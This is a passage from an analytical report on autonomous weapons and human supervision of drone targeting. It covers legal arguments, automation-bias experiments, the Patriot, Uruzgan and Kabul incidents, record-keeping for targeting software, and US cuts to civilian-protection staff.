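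Firing back might protect the next aircraft, but there is usually time to ask a human operator first, unless the link is down. Arkin's argument also counts against shooting first. He values robots because their commanders can sacrifice them when a target is uncertain, and a drone that killed people to save itself would lose that advantage.

| Argument | Lorry in a town, link working | Mobile radar, link jammed | Missile flying at the drone |
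|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | strong, and the crew has time for it | strong if civilians may be nearby | weak if the drone only evades or intercepts |
| Responsibility | a crew that sees the images can answer for the attack | depends on what the commander knew at launch | little difficulty |
| Dignity | applies to the driver and passengers | applies to the radar's operators | does not apply to the missile |
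| Escalation | limited for one slow aircraft | serious, as the enemy may expect a larger attack to follow | small, unless the drone fires back |
| Arkin's argument | supports a software veto | supports a software veto | supports accepting the loss of the drone |
| Speed | weak | moderate | strong for evasion |
| Jamming | does not apply | strong | strong for evasion |

### People and military objects

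In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gives two reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people, while only restricting those that target military objects. Weapons that target people could kill wounded, sick or surrendering fighters, which might break the ban on denying quarter. They could also spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in the same month the UN and the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing.

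The first reason is legal, and it is strong. Whether an enemy radar is a military objective does not depend on what its operators have done that day, but a man in civilian clothes is a lawful target only if his actions make him one, and even a soldier in uniform is protected if he surrenders. Attacks on people therefore require more legal judgement, though a commander still has to consider bystanders around the radar.

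The dignity argument distinguishes less clearly between targeting objects and targeting people. A missile that targets a radar van also kills its operators, and a warship may have 200 people on board. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that people will die, it is not obviously acceptable just because the target profile describes the van they are in. Supporters of the ICRC's position can reply that the operators die because they are operating a weapon, which a commander has judged to be a lawful target, whereas a profile of a person makes a human body the target. This difference is real, but it is better at justifying a rule that armed forces could apply than at fully explaining why a machine may decide that the operators will die.

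### What better technology could change

Several objections to autonomous weapons could weaken as the technology improves. Better sensors could distinguish a rifle from a rake, and better software might recognise more surrenders. Freezing and testing the software would make a force's own weapons more predictable, though not the enemy's. If software someday made proportionality judgements that experienced commanders accepted as readily as their own, much of the argument that these decisions need human legal judgement would no longer hold, but Asaro's claim that the law requires people to make them would remain.

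Greater accuracy would not answer the dignity argument, since Heyns and Asaro already assume a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. Sparrow's responsibility argument becomes stronger as machines improve. If a simple weapon goes wrong, the officer is responsible, as with a stray shell, but the more a machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame anyone else. Only a machine that could itself deserve punishment would solve this problem, and Sparrow doubts that one will ever exist. He adds that such a machine would defeat its own purpose, because its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's.

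Technology could also weaken the case for autonomy. A link that is harder to jam, or that can still carry a single photograph, reduces the number of attacks for which no person is available. Software that warns a crew about a bystander they missed would provide much of the protection Arkin hopes for, if the crew pays attention to it.

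## How well people supervise automated targeting

Asaro proposes that software advise a crew but leave the decision to them. This arrangement protects civilians only if the crew rejects bad advice and uses good advice. Experiments and accidents suggest that people often fail at both, although few of the experiments tested trained crews.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checks. It can lead a crew to act on wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. For instance, the crew may approve an attack on drainpipes that the software has labelled as launch tubes. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the crew fails to act because the software raised no alarm. The crew may, for example, overlook a family in a courtyard where the software marked nobody.

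More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the warship *Vincennes* had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the airliner down. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. If five in six alarms are wrong, as in the earlier example of a drone over ordinary traffic, a crew may start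 to dismiss all of them, including the correct ones.

### Experiments on advice about targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

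Participants, who were members of the public, changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Random advice contradicts any answer about half the time, so they changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements. With AI advice, the chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but the differences are modest. A change was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

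In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, who were civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

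The cadets' training in warfare and AI may explain part of this gap, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. West Point cadets are future officers but not drone crews, and none of them had to make a real decision about an attack.

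Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept an answer simply because they were confident in it.

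*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred much more often in a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight overhead images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its assessment, they could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's assessments were random.

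| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants gave way even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. A more humanlike robot made little difference.

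These participants were not trained crews either, and Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on real targeting procedures. Their percentages count only disagreements, while the cadets' percentages count every trial with wrong advice. The most important difference is probably that the cadets could check the advice against a picture, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of one. A drone crew with clear video is more like the cadets, while a crew with only a symbol on a map has even less to check the advice against than Holbrook's participants had.

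### Long watches and several aircraft

In these experiments people made a dozen or so decisions, whereas a drone crew may watch an empty road for hours. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Neither experiment used drone crews, but both tasks resemble looking for one launcher among hundreds of lorries.

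Supervisors also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the US Army's air defences. He explains that people who only monitor a system notice unusual events later, and take longer to step in, than people who operate it. A sensor operator who has followed the lorry by hand for an hour may remember that it stopped at a school, which a supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds would still have to find out.

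Supervising several aircraft at once makes these problems worse. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets. With 16, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The study also suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. This is better evidence than most because the participants were military personnel. However, redirecting missiles takes less visual work than following a lorry through traffic, so the study does not show that one person could supervise 12 drones.

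*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a simulation closer to drone control. Participants guided many aircraft past a danger zone while an AI recommended routes that they could accept, reject or ignore. But the 32 participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook, and the main result is about trust and blame rather than how many aircraft a person can handle.

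### Thirty seconds for each alarm

If software on a group of drones raises 120 alarms an hour, about as many as the single drone in the earlier example raised in a day, one reviewer has 30 seconds for each. If radio calls, notes and conversations with the commander take up a third of the hour, that falls to 20 seconds. If each photograph also takes four seconds to arrive, the reviewer has 16 seconds left to assess it.

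Alarms also do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and a reviewer who spends 25 seconds on each is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, an alarm waits about a minute on average before review. A lorry travelling at 20 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in that time.

The table shows how many people the force would need to review 120 alarms an hour if the reviewers worked without a pause, and how many if they were busy no more than 70% of the time.

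| Review time per alarm | Reviewers working without a pause | Reviewers busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 29 |

Even a low rate of automation bias matters with this many alarms. If 16% are right, as in the earlier example, about 101 of the 120 alarms each hour are false. A reviewer who wrongly accepted 8.3% of those, the rate at which the cadets switched to wrong answers, would confirm about eight civilian vehicles an hour as military. Real crews could do better because they have other information, or worse because their shifts are longer.

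### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley says engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, and operators had few chances to influence what its automatic mode did.

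On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had also failed, as Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament. The Patriot crew therefore believed a missile was flying at them.

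The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment had a problem. This seems to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it was firing by itself.

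The crew could have held fire, but they would have risked their lives on the system being wrong, with almost no other information to go on. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The people who set the classification criteria, the rules and the training had made the more important decisions earlier. The British inquiry judged the criteria too loose and the rules not robust enough.

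To add a human check, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks after the first accident, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but found an American F-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

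An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. By his count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18%.

Experts disagree about the main cause. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the lack of a way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead emphasises flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley stresses misplaced trust and poor training, and says that a system with an inadequately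 trained crew is in effect fully automated. These explanations are compatible, because a crew needs both a system that gives it real choices and the training to know when to use them.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But in 2010 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that the Patriot was too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

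The Tornado case is a poor guide to most drone attacks because a drone crew usually has more than a minute to decide and is not in danger itself. The F-18 case is more relevant. If a drone already has an approved target profile and will attack once its weapons are armed, an order to arm them as preparation becomes an order to attack. Designers can prevent this by requiring a separate action that only authorises one particular attack.

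### The reports about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. It is not drone software, but it is the best-known case in which people reportedly had very little time to check a machine's recommendations for attacks.

The claim comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. In the main passage, reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The Israeli military replied that the system's output is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions, according to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

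Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that checks lasted only seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Without records of how long reviewers took, outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

But the military's reply does not contradict the claim, because a person can formally make a decision in 20 seconds. The content of the check matters as much as its length. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If most of the people Lavender wrongly marked were men, checking the target's sex would catch few of these errors, however long the check took.

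### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Indirect evidence supports showing the crew raw images. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which showed less of the aircraft. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or habit may explain part of the difference. A stronger argument for showing images is that a crew without them cannot check a label at all. But images take time to study, so a force that adds them without reducing the number of alarms may gain little.

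The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Kahn and colleagues told participants that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for those described as extensively tested, while civilians made almost no distinction. This suggests that people with suitable training respond to information about reliability. But both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the reassuring description led cadets to place unwarranted trust in the advice. A badly calibrated confidence score could mislead a drone crew in the same way. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

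Requiring people to make their own judgement before they see the system's advice is promising but not sufficient. Participants in all these aircraft and drone-strike experiments had to do this, and many still changed their answers to match the advice. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helps. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which similar measures, such as time to deliberate before the advice appeared, reduced overtrust, but the task in that study was planning healthy meals.

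A first judgement is also not fully independent if the crew sees only vehicles the software has flagged, because the flag is itself a recommendation. Mixing in some unflagged vehicles would help. Long use of the software may also bias the crew's own judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A crew that has accepted "launcher" labels on drainpipes for months may make the same mistake unaided. The first judgement is still useful as a record, because a force can require a second reviewer whenever someone changes an answer to match the software.

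A force can measure automation bias directly by mixing known test cases in with the real alarms. If 5% of 120 alarms an hour are tests, a reviewer sees 48 of them in eight hours. Five wrong approvals would suggest an error rate of about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 23%. The force would therefore need results from several shifts to judge one reviewer. Test cases also make real targets seem less rare, which should reduce misses if Wolfe's finding applies to crews. Some of the tests should be difficult, since Hawley blames the Army's reliance on rote drills for leaving Patriot crews unprepared. The test system must have no connection to the weapons, because the F-18 shootdown began with a target that did not exist.

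The Navy missile study supports limiting the number of aircraft per crew, but does not give a number for drones. A limit on alarms per crew would be more useful, since one aircraft over a city can produce more work than four over a desert. When alarms exceed the limit, the extra ones should wait or go to another crew, and no alarm should lead to an attack until someone has reviewed it.

There is good laboratory evidence for rotating reviewers. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the usual decline in attention. But a new reviewer has not seen what happened earlier, such as a lorry stopping at a school. Rotation within a shift is different from moving people out of a job before they become truly proficient, which Hawley says happens to Patriot operators.

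## How oversight of long drone missions is organised

On a flight of more than a day, the people who decide on an attack depend on what earlier shifts tell them. Armed forces try to keep that information accurate with a fixed chain of people, written rules and records. American investigators have described two attacks that killed civilians even though such a chain and rules were in place.

### The people in the chain

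In American and British practice, most strikes involve at least these people:

| Person or team | Part in an attack on the lorry |
|---|---|
| Pilot | flies and commands the aircraft, releases the weapon |
| Sensor operator | points the camera, guides the missile |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | passes reports between the crew and the analysts |
| Video analysts and screeners | study the video from another base and report tubes, weapons or children |
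| Ground controller | speaks to the aircraft for the commander and clears it to fire |
| Commander with engagement authority | decides whether to attack |
| Legal adviser | tells the commander what the law and the rules allow |

British Reaper crews counted the mission intelligence coordinator as their third member. When British aircraft fly in a coalition, a British officer known as the red card holder can refuse a target the coalition proposes.

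Information passes through many people along this chain. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book on drone warfare, describes the arrangement during the Uruzgan attack of 2010. One analyst watched the screen while another typed up their conclusions. Screeners forwarded these by text chat to the mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada, who told the pilot, who radioed the controller in Afghanistan, who told the commander. That put five people between the first analyst and the commander. If each passes on a doubt 90% of the time, it reaches the commander only 59% of the time.

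A ground commander whose troops are under threat can often approve a strike alone, while a planned attack may need approval from a general or a minister. Governments can move this authority to a higher or lower level. In March 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, reported that the level of authorisation required for lethal force had fallen. Lawyers advise on strikes but do not decide on them. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine keeps commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use.

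### Rules of engagement, identification and expected harm

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for example by forbidding attacks on houses, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. They usually allow force more readily in self-defence, because soldiers could die if they wait. The people who ordered the Uruzgan and Kabul attacks believed they were stopping a threat of this kind.

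In American usage, positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a lawful target. A crew can positively identify a launcher without knowing who drives it. No percentage defines "reasonable certainty", so an analyst and a commander can use the term for very different degrees of confidence.

Collateral damage estimation predicts how many civilians an attack would harm. The American method has five levels, and the staff stop at the first one that leaves no civilians or civilian buildings at risk:

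1. Confirm that the target is valid and look for protected places nearby, such as a clinic.
2. Compare the size of the target with the area that typical weapons would affect.
3. Choose a particular weapon and fuse, and repeat the comparison.
4. Refine the result, for example by considering how nearby walls would stop fragments.
5. If civilians are still at risk, estimate the casualties from the number of people likely to be there at that hour.

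A high estimate usually sends the decision to a more senior commander, but estimates can quickly go out of date. If a missile endangers anyone within 30 metres, the danger area is about 2,800 square metres. At three in the morning, with one person outdoors per 10,000 square metres, the expected number of people in that area is 0.3. On a market morning, with one person per 50 square metres, it is 57.

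The method does not account for people who walk into the area unexpectedly, and it depends on staff having identified the target correctly. If they mistake a family's car for a fighter's, the estimate may include the neighbours but will not count the family as civilians.

### The power to stop an attack

Anyone in the chain who sees a problem may call for a halt, whatever their rank. This right is useful only if the objection reaches the person who can act on it. On 1 April 2018, an American strike on a vehicle near El Buur, Somalia, killed civilians. The investigation file, in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, includes a finding that staff disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle and that nobody passed the disagreement on.

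To address this fault, the command's instructions in the same file, *Action on Findings and Recommendations* (2018), require staff to brief the task force on any discrepancy, however far the strike has progressed. Everyone in the operations centre is also "empowered to speak up at any point". The duty to report is more useful than the permission to speak up, because a junior analyst may hesitate to stop a colonel's attack but will find it easier to fill in a required line stating that two people counted the passengers differently.

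### A mission of 30 hours

Suppose a drone takes off at 18:00 on Monday to look for launchers. The launch crew hands it to the first mission crew at 18:30. New mission crews take over at 02:00, 10:00 and 18:00 on Tuesday, and a recovery crew takes control at 23:30 and lands it at midnight. The drone is handed over five times in 30 hours, not counting handovers among the analysts and at headquarters.

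At 22:41 the first crew sees a lorry leave an orchard carrying a long object. By 02:00 the lorry is parked in a yard. The table compares giving the second crew only a conclusion at handover with also giving it the information it needs to check that conclusion.

| Item | Conclusion only | Enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the identification | "Launcher in the yard" | the software scored it 84%; one analyst saw tubes, in infrared and only from behind |
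| Doubts | none | a second analyst thinks they are pipes; the lorry was out of sight under a bridge for 40 seconds |
| Civilians | "No civilians seen" | a woman and two children went into the house at 23:20 and have not come out; a wall hides the north side of the yard |
| Approvals | "Cleared to strike" | the commander's approval of 23:05 covered the open road and lapsed at 23:15, when the lorry entered the yard; no approval is in force |

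With the fuller version, the second crew knows that it needs a view from the side. At 06:40, in daylight, it gets one and watches men unload drainpipes. The crew then has to withdraw the identification everywhere the first crew's report went, including the headquarters map and any other aircraft that received the track.

If a correction misses one copy, the error can return. At 18:00 headquarters might send the fourth crew a report of a launcher in that yard, which somebody copied from the map before it was corrected. A crew that doesn't know about the pipes would take this for a new, independent report. A log showing where each identification came from, and who withdrew it and why, would prevent the mistake.

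The new crew can watch alongside the old one for a quarter of an hour before taking control, and repeat the main points back to them. If the analysts change shift at a different hour from the crew, someone on duty always remembers the last few hours. Approvals should lapse at a handover unless the commander renews them with the new crew, because they become outdated over time and the new crew may have questions the old one did not ask.

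### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, about a dozen American special operations soldiers were looking for insurgents in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. Two SUVs and a pickup truck full of people were on a road three and a half miles (5.6 km) away, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The ground commander believed the vehicles were carrying insurgents who meant to outflank his men.

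An AC-130 gunship and a Predator drone, a smaller forerunner of the Reaper, were watching the vehicles. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes*, an essay that cites the investigation file, the ground controller told their crews that he needed positive identification "to start dropping". At 05:34 the gunship left, and only the Predator remained. Around the same time, the Predator's pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners in Florida reported a possible weapon. The crew, who had been calling the people "passengers" and "guys", began calling them military-age males.

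Four minutes later the screeners reported two children beside one of the SUVs. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes how the crew passed the message on. The mission intelligence coordinator read it out and added that he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the controller about a "possible rifle" in one vehicle and "two possible children" in another, which made the rifle and the children sound equally uncertain. The screeners had not written "possible" about the children. The pilot later told the investigator that he used the word when the crew was not sure of something a screener had reported.

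After the drone crew had watched the vehicles for several hours, the commander had helicopters attack them. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 people, all civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present. The helicopter crews were close enough to notice this, but the drone crew had not recognised it in hours of watching.

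Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down whatever suggested that the convoy was harmless. The command posts above the ground commander failed to analyse the crew's reports. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) recounts that two command posts then waited 12 hours to report likely civilian deaths, although the drone's video showed women and children.

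General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two lower-ranking ones. He approved harder training scenarios, a mobile team to train command posts, and retraining in how to report civilian casualties. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the crew and provide new guidance on drone tactics.

Another recommendation was to standardise the words people use under stress, which the Pentagon has still not finished doing. In February 2026 its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General, issued an advisory that called for standard targeting terminology, but classified the whole text.

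Holder (2022), who studied the transcripts that Article 36 published, argues that compliance with the law is too weak a safeguard because the people involved can work to make an attack count as lawful. The controller who requested positive identification was right that nobody should fire without it, but a crew that hears identification described as the last obstacle to an attack may look for evidence that removes the obstacle.

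### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed at least 182 people, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The forces fired a missile that killed him, two other men and seven children at his family's home. Five of the children were seven or younger, according to ages published by CIVIC, an American group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

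The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors", communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief. He saw no reason to doubt the original intelligence about an attack. Janes reported that he told reporters the error probably lay in linking that intelligence to a specific house and car. After making that link, people mistook water containers for explosives.

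The clearest contrary information was in the drone's video. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the video contained evidence of a child at the house two minutes before launch. Nobody noticed it in time. Ahmadi's employer could have explained what he was doing that day, but was not part of the chain.

General Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information about the overall situation during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. He warned against applying his findings to other drone strikes, since this one was a hurried act of self-defence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that the whole programme's methods are flawed. The objection is a good one, because although haste may explain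 why people missed a child in the last two minutes, they had eight hours to question whether they were following the right car.

The Pentagon classified General Said's full report. US Central Command, which was then responsible for operations in Afghanistan, had begun its own investigation but never finished it. The command released 66 redacted pages only after the New York Times sued, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Common Dreams, summarising the newspaper's analysis, says officials knew the strike had probably killed civilians, including children, and misled the public about it.

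### Why hours of watching did not help

In both attacks, people had watched the target for hours and a person made the decision, so both would usually be labelled as having a human in the loop. The long observation may even have done harm, because it gave people more chances to misread innocent behaviour.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose one car in 200 is a real threat, and the watchers see the driver make 12 ordinary stops. A harmless driver and an attacker are equally likely to make each stop, so the stops provide no evidence and the probability of a threat should stay at 0.5%. If the watchers already suspect the driver, they may treat each stop as slightly suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. After 12 stops, their estimate of the odds has risen by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, which gives a probability of 39%. After four more, their estimate is 77%.

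More surveillance therefore helps only if somebody uses it to test the identification. One method is a red team, a person or group whose job is to argue that the target is harmless. The red team should start from the raw video, because a log full of labels like "military-age males" would repeat the crew's assumptions. It should also report directly to the commander, or its doubts will pass through the same five people as everyone else's.

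### What to record when software takes part

McHale's investigators could trace the word "possible" because they had the chat messages and radio transcripts and could question the people who had used it. The Pentagon released the file in 28 parts, including the Department of Defense's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). Investigators cannot question a detector, but they can run it again on the same images if the force has kept both.

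| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and alarm thresholds | whether the same program makes the same mistake again |
| Sensor data, with times and camera directions | whether the tubes, or a child, were visible |
| All alerts, including those the software withdrew | what the crew could have known |
| A copy of each screen | whether the crew saw an image or only a symbol |
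| Human responses, with times | how long people looked and who disagreed |
| Approvals and their limits | whether the attack was still within them |

A rerun requires uncompressed video, because the detector may have worked from the uncompressed images. Thirty hours of uncompressed video take up about 20 terabytes, but a force could keep only the ten seconds around each alert. At the earlier example's rate of 119 alerts a day, this comes to about 280 gigabytes for the whole flight. An object that the detector missed produces no alert, so the aircraft should also keep one uncompressed frame every second, which adds about 670 gigabytes. The saved footage then fits on a single small drive.

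If an enemy shoots the aircraft down, its onboard drive is lost too. The aircraft should therefore transmit the alerts, approvals and software version during the flight, which takes little bandwidth. Investigators would still lose the images, except those the crew had received.

### Changing or withdrawing the software

Crews should know the weaknesses of the detector they are using, so a force should not change it during a flight and should give each new version a number, a list of changes and a named approver. A substantial change may also require a new legal review.

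Before a new version flies, testers can run it on a fixed collection of old footage, including the lorries with pipes. The collection has to be large. If an update raises the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 1% to 2%, a test with 300 of them would produce about six false alarms instead of three, which could easily be chance. With 3,000, the rise from about 30 to 60 would be clear. The new version can then run on a few real missions with its output hidden from the crew, who use the old version, so that analysts can compare the two.

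The force should also decide in advance what will make it switch a function off. Sensible triggers include:

- the software raises far more or far fewer alarms per 1,000 vehicles than it did in tests;
- crews reject more of its alarms than expected, or approve known test cases that they should have rejected;
- the aircraft moves into terrain or weather that the tests did not cover;
- the software may have contributed to harm to civilians.

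The second trigger includes test cases because crews with automation bias will reject too few alarms, and a falling rejection rate can be mistaken for success. Withdrawing one function need not ground the drone, which can keep flying and sending video with its target labels switched off. The person who can switch them off should not be judged by the number of targets found.

Forces can pause attacks to review their procedures. In late June 2026 US Southern Command stopped its strikes on suspected drug boats, partly to evaluate its procedures and partly to help after an earthquake in Venezuela. It resumed them in August with revised guidance on positive identification, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The command would not say what it had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause corrected anything.

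The independence of investigators matters as much as their records. McHale was a deputy commander in the headquarters that commanded American forces in Afghanistan, and General Said investigated for the Pentagon. McHale's findings were severe, so an insider can be critical, but the Pentagon decides how much of this work the public sees. The DoD Inspector General, who is more independent than either man, is now evaluating whether American forces followed the standard six-phase targeting cycle in Southern Command's region.

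### American civilian protection after the 2025 cuts

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a civilian harm mitigation and response plan. Its 133 actions included new staff at each command, red-team training, a shared database of incidents, and a research and training centre called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, the advisers' work includes watching who enters and leaves a building to establish whether it is a headquarters or a school, and recommending a smaller bomb where that would spare civilians.

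Much of this stopped in 2025. That February, officials proposed to abolish or shrink the programme, and although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, the services began to dismantle it. DoD Inspector General (2026) found that none of the plan's 11 objectives was fully in place by the end of September 2025. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to enter use on 1 October. The inspector general also doubted that the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the terms for levels of certainty. The lack of standard terms had led to two children being described as "possible children" 15 years earlier.

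| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 people | about two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

The figures for the centre come from The Intercept (2026), and the others from ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people. When Hegseth polled the commanders about cutting the programme, none wanted to abolish it. Central Command's staff warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, an argument about military effectiveness as much as civilians.

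On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Outdated intelligence was to blame, according to early reports on the unpublished investigation. The work of the staff lost in the cuts included checking how buildings were currently used, so the cuts may have contributed, but nobody has publicly shown that a full team would have caught the error. The centre's remaining staff say they may not investigate the strike, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

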